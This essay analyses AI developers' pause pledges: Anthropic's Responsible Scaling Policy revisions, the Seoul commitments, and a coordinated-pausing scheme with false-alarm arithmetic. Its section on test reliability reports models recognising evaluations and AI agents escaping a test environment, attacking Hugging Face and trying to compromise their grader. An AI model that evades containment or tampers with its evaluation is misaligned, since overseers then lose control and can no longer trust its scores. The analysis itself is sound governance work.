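# Conditional and coordinated pause pledges by AI developers, and whether they can meet an absolute safety standard

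## What is an absolute bar, and which pause pledges are meant to meet it?

A pause pledge is an AI company's public promise to halt some part of its work if a specified event occurs. The most important pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These pledges concern catastrophic harm, which in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic develops the Claude models and first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it manages such risks, in September 2023.

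Suppose a developer called Alder is about to train its next model, and its staff put the chance that the model leads to a catastrophe at 2 per cent. A rival, Birch, is a few months behind, takes less care, and will build a comparable model whatever Alder does. Alder's staff put the risk from Birch's model at 5 per cent. (The companies and figures are invented.) If Alder stops, Birch's model still gets built, but if Alder goes ahead, it knowingly runs a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. A gap of a few months is realistic. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the gap between leading US companies at often only a few months and the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A developer that halted for half a year could therefore lose its lead.

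A relative standard judges a developer by comparison with its competitors. Alder passes this standard because its 2 per cent is lower than Birch's 5 per cent. An absolute bar is a standard that a developer must meet whatever its competitors do. Under an absolute bar, Birch's 5 per cent has no bearing on whether Alder may proceed.

An absolute bar can be a risk limit, meaning a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. If the limit were one in a thousand, Alder would exceed it by a factor of twenty, and would still do so if Birch were ten times as reckless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a real example, or close to one. It describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The sentence gives no figure, so how strict the limit is depends heavily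 on what counts as "acceptable".

The other form is a conduct rule, which forbids an act whatever others do. An example is "No company may build superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Alder would break this rule by building the system even if it cut its risk estimate from 2 per cent to one in a million. Some critics of the whole effort to build such AI prefer a conduct rule because better safeguards or evidence can't earn a developer permission to go on, as they can under a risk limit.

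Not every stern critic holds a conduct rule, though. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would make a developer's obligations depend in the end on what a competitor does. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues for halting AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiation fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race, Lifland would have developers resume, as slowly as they can without losing to China.

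The difference between the two standards also explains why people who agree on the facts about a company can disagree about its merits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which the company adopts careful practices and competition for staff and customers leads other companies to copy them. Amodei counts the strategy a success if overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies that Anthropic's "top" is "still woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz could accept everything Amodei claims about the company's influence on its rivals and still hold this view, because he is measuring against a fixed level of safety.

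### How Anthropic draws the line

Developers use this distinction themselves. In Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic writes that its previous policy committed it to bring its models' "absolute risk levels" down to acceptable levels whether or not other frontier developers did the same. Under the new policy, it considers the risk from all developers together. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safety measures while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the passage almost word for word.

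For Alder and Birch, the argument needs the further premise that Alder's presence at the frontier makes Birch less dangerous. Without that effect, and if the two models' risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is Birch's 5 per cent if Alder stops. If Alder goes ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9 per cent. On these numbers, Alder should stop even if it cares only about the total risk. Going ahead would lower the total only if Alder's presence cut Birch's risk from 5 per cent to below roughly 3. This might happen if Birch adopted Alder's published safety methods, or if Alder's models helped to defend against Birch's. Perhaps a leading developer does have that much influence. Either way, whether Alder should go ahead now depends on facts about Birch, so the standard is not an absolute bar.

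Anthropic's policy now treats absolute risk as something to estimate and disclose rather than as a limit. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the absolute risk from each threat that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that the risks from its own systems look relatively lower once one counts the risks that other systems unavoidably pose. If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with an oversight role. Anthropic may therefore conclude that the absolute risk is high, publish that conclusion, obtain the approvals and continue.

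Some commitments in the new policy hold regardless of what rivals do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give the example of Anthropic's existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, which the company promises to maintain unilaterally. These commitments specify which safeguards Anthropic will keep in place, but they don't limit how much risk may remain with those safeguards.

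### The parts of a pledge

Any pause pledge can be broken down into six parts: who makes it, what triggers the duty to pause, what stops, who judges whether the trigger has occurred, what ends the pause, and what happens if the company breaks the pledge. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, are short enough to analyze in full. The text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

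The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and each makes its commitment individually. Each company sets its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It does so with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and may define the thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or other factors. If mitigations cannot keep the risk below a threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company makes this judgment itself, and may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold. The text has no separate rule for ending a halt, though it implies that a company may restart once its mitigations suffice. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty in the text, and a signatory may change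 how it meets them if it explains the change publicly.

This is an absolute bar in form, specifically a risk limit, because none of its clauses refer to competitors. Each company sets the bar for itself and may later change it.

People easily overlook which work a pause stops. In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first big stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a delay of this kind, if research continues meanwhile, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (he thinks his forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect). This estimate deserves some caution because it doesn't come from observation, but a small effect is plausible because researchers can keep improving their training methods while the big model's training is on hold.

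It matters who judges whether a developer must pause, because a developer that judges itself stands to lose money by pausing. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this problem as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration.

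Under one of Anthropic's current commitments, a pause can end in two ways. The commitment, in Version 3.0, applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That argument is a restart condition, meaning something a developer must show before a pause may end. But the promise also lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. This works as an escape clause, a term that releases a developer from its pledge if less careful rivals are catching up or ahead. Williams and Freund point out that the older policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote, which made all its commitments conditional in principle. The sentence about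 "acceptable levels" in Version 2.2 was therefore less absolute than it looked.

The trigger is the most useful part for sorting pledges. The examples in this table are inventions.

| Pledge | Trigger | Who can tell whether it has occurred | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-triggered | The developer's own model shows a named dangerous capability and lacks adequate safeguards | The developer, or testers it admits | "If a model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, we will stop training it until outside testers fail to break its safeguards." |
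| Rival-conditional | Named competitors also pause | Someone with a view inside the competitors | "We will stop training larger models on the day Birch does, for as long as an auditor confirms that Birch has stopped." |
| Government-conditional | Governments require a pause or agree on one | The governments concerned | "If the United States and China agree to halt such training, we will halt too and admit inspectors." |

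Commitments do not always fit one row. Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with comparably powerful models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own work until, as far as it can tell, its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. This resembles a rival-conditional pledge but is not quite one, because the condition is how safe the rivals are rather than whether they have stopped.

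Other statements are not pledges. Anthropic writes in Version 3.4 that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its listed commitments do not cover. This may well be sincere, and it gives outsiders some idea of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could consider pausing, decide against it, and still have kept its word, whatever the circumstances.

### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause is a halt to specified training, research or deployment that the developer can later lift. Pacing is slowing AI progress without stopping it. Amodei (2026), the most prominent advocate of pacing, distinguishes the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. In his second essay he proposes, for instance,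 a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could continue training but could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" there, although he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

News reports tend to blur these terms. The day that essay appeared, a CNN report published by Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, said the company had "paused" general releases and also covered the postponed pretraining run. The postponement is a pause in the sense defined above, but it applies to one training run for a matter of weeks, and the company's declared policy is pacing.

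Unlike a pause, a permanent ban has no restart condition. Both might leave the same data centres idle and the same models untrained for years, but only a developer under a pause can work towards evidence that would let it start again.

Alder still has a model that it thinks carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose it has promised to stop if Birch stops, but Birch does not, or to stop if governments agree on a halt, but the talks collapse. In either case its pledge does not require it to stop, and it may have promised nothing about what it will do when the condition is not met. An absolute bar would still require Alder to meet the risk limit or refrain from the forbidden act.

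## How would a joint pause triggered by dangerous capabilities work?

Alder's choice would be easier if whatever obliged it to stop also obliged Birch to. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme, developed at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every participating developer pauses related work until investigators have understood the danger and dealt with it. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme pauses no work until a model fails a test.

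### The five steps

The scheme begins with dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something harmful, such as finding security holes in software, manipulating people or helping to develop a biological weapon. Alaga and Schuett would test only frontier models. They leave open whether the developer or an outside body writes and runs the tests, and what score counts as a failure. They want the danger threshold to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

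If a model fails, its developer pauses on its own. It stops training the model, including fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour), and does not release it. The pause also covers similar models, since they may have the same capability. The developer restricts customers' access to similar models already in use. Participants would therefore have to keep the weights of their frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, because a developer can't recall weights once other people have downloaded them. The developer also stops publishing related research so that others can't quickly reproduce the capability. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether it should also stop doing that research.

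The other developers then hear of the failure, either from the developer itself or through an intermediary such as an auditor. They too stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use and hold back related publications. Work on dissimilar models continues everywhere, so the scope of the pause depends on which models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures, but they set no thresholds. Birch could use a narrow definition to carry on by pointing to some difference in its model's design, while a broad definition would mean that a single failure halts most of the industry.

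During the pause, the developer of the failed model isolates it, guards it against theft and tries to find out why it failed. The developer then tries to make the model safer, for instance by training it further, and prepares controls on who may use it and how. An outside body should probably oversee the investigation.

Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the danger threshold, so a model may need to pass harder and more varied tests to end a pause than to avoid one. They concede that whoever decides will need some discretion.

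### An invented case

Suppose Alder, Birch and a third developer, Cedar, have hired the same auditor. The auditor gives each new model ten attempts to take over a simulated company network without human help. A model that succeeds more than twice fails the test. Alder's half-trained model succeeds six times.

Alder stops training the model that day. It also postpones a smaller model that was to use the same training data, limits access to an earlier model in the same family and withdraws a paper on its training method. The auditor tells Birch and Cedar that a model has failed the network test and describes the model's general design. Birch is training a model of roughly the same size and kind, so it stops too. Cedar continues working on its small weather-prediction model.

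Alder cuts its model off from outside networks. With the auditor's help, Alder traces the ability to a large set of hacking exercises in the training data, retrains the model without them and adds a monitor that blocks attempts at intrusion. The auditor then tests the model with fifty attempts on unfamiliar networks and allows at most one success. The model passes in the eleventh week.

Meanwhile, Birch's own model has never failed a test, and by the third week its managers want to go on. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a rule to the contrary, the other developers will probably want to restart before the one whose model failed. If the auditor tests Birch's model and clears it, Birch gains eight weeks on Alder, whose managers will remember this the next time one of their models gets a borderline score. If the auditor makes Birch wait, Birch loses time because of another developer's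 failure. It is hard to see a restart rule that avoids both problems.

### Who decides, and what a breach costs

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in how firmly they bind participants. The column on leaving is partly inferred from each version's legal form.

| Version | Who decides when work restarts | Who can leave | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
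| Public pressure | Each developer for itself | Any developer, at any time | Bad publicity |
| Contract between developers | The developers together | A developer willing to pay the penalty | The contractual penalty, and reputation |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | A developer that breaks or ends its audit contract | Damages under the contract, and reputation |
| Legal duty | A regulator, advised by the auditor | Nobody within the law's reach | Fines |

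In the version that relies on public pressure alone, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, and outside researchers can then raise concerns. This is close to what companies already did in 2023, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions.

A contract adds outside testing, penalties and an arbitrator for disputes, but courts in many countries will not readily force a company to honor it. If a pause would cost Birch $500 million and the penalty is $100 million, Birch saves $400 million by refusing to pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also describe a variant in which each company deals only with an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which would make pausing a condition of membership.

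They find the shared auditor particularly promising because it balances what would be good for society against what companies might accept. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone, and could use its access to the models to check compliance to some extent. In 2023 they thought only one organisation, ARC Evals (since renamed METR), could do the job. Developers might well hesitate to give a single auditor so much power over their revenue. If each hired its own auditor instead, a company that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

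A legal duty should produce the highest compliance, and it is the only version that involves a democratically legitimate body in the decision. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually impose such a duty. They worry that legislation takes time, developers may lobby for weak rules, and regulators may be reluctant to enforce them.

Whether developers can leave the pause matters a great deal for an absolute safety standard. A developer that pays the penalty and resumes training owes nothing more under the contract, but its payment does not reduce the risk from its model.

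### What Alaga and Schuett think could go wrong

Nobody had tried such a scheme when Alaga and Schuett wrote about it, and they acknowledge that the benefits they expect are plausible but not backed by evidence. They also name several obstacles that could defeat it outright. One is competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight wrote in its 2026 analysis *AI Pacing Agreements* that joint commitments to slow down raise significant issues under US antitrust law. Another obstacle is enforcement, because public attention may fade while the profits from breaking a pause grow.

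Testing creates further opportunities for evasion. A developer might release a different model from the one the auditor examined, even without bad faith. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited before its release in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI deployed. A developer might also train its models to pass the known tests without making them any less dangerous. Secret test questions and long evaluations with people involved at several stages would make this harder.

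Safety research is difficult to separate from the work that a pause is supposed to stop. Some techniques for making models safer also make them more capable, so a developer could advance during a pause without meaning to. It could also save up improvements in its methods and combine them after the pause, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. I think this deserves more weight than Alaga and Schuett give it. Lifland estimates that postponing a training run delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, assuming that research continues in the meantime, and the scheme leaves open whether research must stop.

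They consider disagreement over which tests to use, resistance from investors and the danger that auditors will leak trade secrets to be less serious obstacles. They also list ways a working scheme could do harm. It could create a false sense of security. A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. Repeated warnings about models that turn out to be harmless could lead people to ignore a justified one.

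Alaga and Schuett also think the concern that a pause by US companies would let Chinese companies catch up is overblown. They argue that pauses would be too short to matter much, that US export controls limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies have less incentive to build frontier models. The first argument looks weak if Amodei is right that Chinese models trail US models by only six to twelve months, since a pause of even a few months would use up a good part of that lead.

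### False alarms and missed dangers

Any test will sometimes fail a safe model, and under a joint scheme one such failure pauses every developer. Suppose that five developers each evaluate four models a year, that all twenty models are safe, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing. The chance that all twenty pass is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one needless joint pause in a year is about 64 per cent.

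A developer that paused only when its own models failed the test would have about a 19 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^4) of a needless pause each year. Joining the scheme more than triples that chance, and most of the false alarms come from models that the developer did not build and can't fix. To cut the yearly chance of a needless joint pause to 10 per cent, the developers would need a test that wrongly fails only about one safe model in 200.

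They could instead change how many failures trigger a pause, but this changes the chance of a pause for dangerous models as well as safe ones. Suppose a single round of testing catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time. The table compares three rules, assuming errors in separate rounds are independent.

| Rule for pausing | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of a needless joint pause in a year |
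|---|---|---|
| The model fails a single round | 20% | 64% |
| The model fails both of two rounds | 36% | 5% |
| The model fails either of two rounds | 4% | 87% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A needless three-week pause costs five companies some revenue, while a missed danger might kill a great many people, and this favours a rule that triggers pauses easily. But the companies must also be willing to stay in the agreement. A developer that has stopped three times for harmless models has a good argument for leaving, and from outside it would be hard to tell an honest false alarm from one that a competitor had engineered.

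Shorter pauses would make false alarms less disruptive. All five developers could stop at the first failure and restart within days if the model passed a second round of tests, although false alarms would be frequent. Developers would also restart work on a dangerous model if it passed the second round, so the chance of missing one would be 36 per cent, the same as when a pause requires two failures. Alaga and Schuett's higher safety threshold guards against this, but it makes false alarms last longer because a safe model that fails by mistake must then pass a harder test.

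### How far can developers trust the tests?

Alaga and Schuett called the lack of reliable evaluations the most obvious bottleneck for their scheme. In 2023 they knew of ready-to-use tests only for power-seeking behaviour, meaning a model's attempts to gain power that its developers did not intend. Developers have many more tests now, but some evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives new reasons to doubt their reliability.

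A model may recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. This doesn't show that the models would behave differently under test. But if a model did, the errors in separate rounds would not be independent, because a model that hid an ability in the first round could hide it again in the second. The 4 per cent in the table would then be far too low.

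Models can also interfere with the test, and a score is unreliable if the model being tested can alter it. Holland & Knight recount that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The episode also bears out Alaga and Schuett's warning that some evaluations resemble gain-of-function research (making a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it), because testers have to encourage a model to try something harmful to find out whether it can.

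Capability test results are often unclear. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold, although tests had not shown that it had. A company acting alone can take such a precaution and bear the consequences itself. In a joint scheme, treating an unclear result as a failure would also stop four competitors, who would probably demand stronger evidence, but some dangerous models would get through if unclear results counted as passes. The participants would have to agree on a rule before the first unclear result, because afterwards each would know which rule suited it.

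### Support and adoption

Alaga and Schuett's pausing proposal cites a survey in which 93 per cent of respondents agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Schuett was also the lead author of the survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The team invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied in April and May 2023. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement about pausing averaged 1.6. Respondents from AI companies averaged 1.4 and the others 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

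This is good evidence that the idea had support among people working on AI safety and governance in 2023, but it is weaker evidence of support for a joint pause. The statement concerned what a lab should do about its own development, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "sufficiently dangerous" meant. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement throughout the survey. The reviews described in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* praise the survey but raise similar concerns about bias in the sample and the gap between agreeing with a practice and carrying it out. The least popular of the fifty statements, with an average of 0.4, was that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. A joint pause would require notice of a failed test rather than a release, but it also depends on competitors sharing information.

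Developers do not appear to have adopted any version of the joint pause, though some parts of one exist. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes conditions for halting in the three company policies it covers, but each company's conditions apply to its own work. Some developers are also beginning to share an evaluator. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, signed national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*. For shared testing to become a joint pause, the companies would also have to agree to stop when another company's model failed.

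The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains no agreement on a joint pause. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the findings. Under the accord, each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, but the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and could discuss a joint trigger at those meetings.

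The Paris declaration of 9 November comes closer. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the text (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training, and all signatories commit to sharing information and early warnings. Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs both warnings and a way to shut models down, but no clause in the declaration obliges one company to shut down its models when another gives a warning. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Google and Meta had not signed, nor had the US and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

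A standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might supply the missing rule. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The new body could require its members to pause when any member's model fails a test, much as Alaga and Schuett proposed for the Frontier Model Forum, but it is unclear whether the companies intend this. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If it did adopt a pause rule, the companies would be setting the threshold for their own pause.

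## What became of the promises to stop at a dangerous capability?

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before its models reached the capability levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

The first version of the RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each for models of a certain capability. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic pledged, in Williams and Freund's summary, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

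This capability-triggered pledge came close to an absolute bar. A footnote allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. If Alder had adopted the same text, it could not have used the footnote merely because Birch was a few months behind and somewhat careless.

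Anthropic had promised to stop unless it met certain safety standards, but it had not yet written some of them. It had specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it was hard to know which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

### How the text changed

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made it more flexible. Anthropic now had to make a case that its models were still far enough from each threshold, whereas it had previously relied on tests specified in advance. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. The interval between full rounds of testing grew from three months to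 six.

The new version also widened the escape clause. A footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic would have to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 exception covered something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, whereas an ordinary competitor could meet the new condition.

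On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not fully follow the first version of its policy. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic also replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an update. It judged that none of this had put safety at much risk, which seems fair. But in three of the four cases, its remedy included changing the policy. For example, it lengthened the testing interval partly because of the late tests.

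Anthropic made two smaller revisions in 2025, both described in the changelog of the current policy. Version 2.1, in March, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company had models at the level below. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities don't divide neatly into levels. But without this commitment, outsiders could no longer count on knowing what would trigger the next level before a model was close to it.

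Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from many users bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed part of the standard just before having to meet it.

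Version 3.0 then dropped the promise itself. It lists the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever others do, and more demanding ones that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the more demanding measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on what competitors do.

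The goals have had some effect. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can prompt useful work, but missing one wouldn't oblige anyone to stop training a model.

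None of the later revisions restored the pledge. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, and Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. Version 3.4, from July, appears to have been the latest version in mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found nothing newer on Anthropic's policy page than a risk report from August. Anthropic may revise the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

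### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's central reason is a collective action problem in which the least careful developers may take the lead if one developer pauses. In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic also describes what it had hoped the old policy would achieve and where those hopes failed.

One hope was that thresholds would create agreement about danger. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead its models entered what the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in which people did laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take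 so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, and nine months later it still couldn't show whether they had been necessary.

This explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade others, but it is a weaker reason for dropping its own pledge. A developer can promise to treat an unclear result as a crossed threshold, and Anthropic did roughly that in 2025. It reported that the ASL-3 safeguards were feasible at reasonable cost. Keeping such a promise becomes much harder if the next safeguards are unaffordable or don't exist.

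Anthropic thinks the higher levels of its policy, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were heading toward requirements it could not meet. It cites a report by RAND, a US research institute, on protecting model weights from theft. The report's strictest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, and the report calls it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these levels loosely enough to meet them, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

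But SL5 is an unusually demanding example. In Version 3.4's industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic calls for security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower, even for AI that can dramatically speed up research. It hasn't promised to reach SL4 alone either.

It is also odd to withdraw a promise to pause because the safeguards may be out of reach, since the promise only mattered if the safeguards were not ready. If no single company could build them, the 2023 policy already required Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. Anthropic's objection must therefore be to the consequences of a long pause.

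Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the dangers would be plain and governments would coordinate the safeguards that one company could not manage. But governments acted slowly, and US politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic would have had to keep its promise without the outside support it had expected.

The case for the rewrite rests mainly on the collective action problem and on how much Anthropic influences its rivals by staying at the frontier. The company offers some evidence of this influence, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP. That effect is real, but it may also lead competitors to copy Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promises.

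### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who argued within Anthropic for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, says that a voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal of such policies. He points out that METR, which promoted them in 2023, already allowed for an escape clause in its proposal. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* that Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

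Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says, however, that Anthropic staff told him the policy was binding. If so, METR's wording matters less, because people who heard this from staff had little reason to check METR's proposal for exceptions.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic broke promises, and that people relied on them. He gives the company credit for admitting the change in advance, but argues that it has made future trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. He reports that some observers have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Such distrust would weaken any agreement to pause jointly, because each participant would have to trust the others to keep it even when doing so went against their interests.

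Williams and Freund partly support both sides. They describe the original policy as a commitment to pause, which contradicts the claim that it was only ever a statement of hopes. But the footnote they cite made the later commitments conditional.

The escape clause helps Karnofsky less than it might seem. By Anthropic's own account, when it issued Version 3.0, careless developers were not yet pulling ahead of one that had paused. Anthropic replaced the whole policy rather than invoking the clause, and so removed the duties that went with it.

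On the other hand, Anthropic always said that the RSP would change, and the policy had a procedure for changing it. Openly withdrawing a commitment before it falls due is also different from secretly breaking it. Anthropic seems to have followed its own procedure and still let down people who had reasonably taken the pledge to mean more.

The procedure for changing the policy is a problem for an absolute bar. Under Version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, with no minimum notice, so the company could publish a weaker policy and act on it the same day. A waiting period of, say, six months before a weaker policy takes effect would give staff, customers and governments time to object.

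In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz writes that readers should treat the new text as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time and relies on making a "strong argument" for safety. He expects the policy to have some influence on what the company does, but thinks nothing in it is likely to bind Anthropic in an important way. He also cites Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, who argues that if Anthropic doesn't meet the rules it recommends to everyone, at least while it is in the lead, voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

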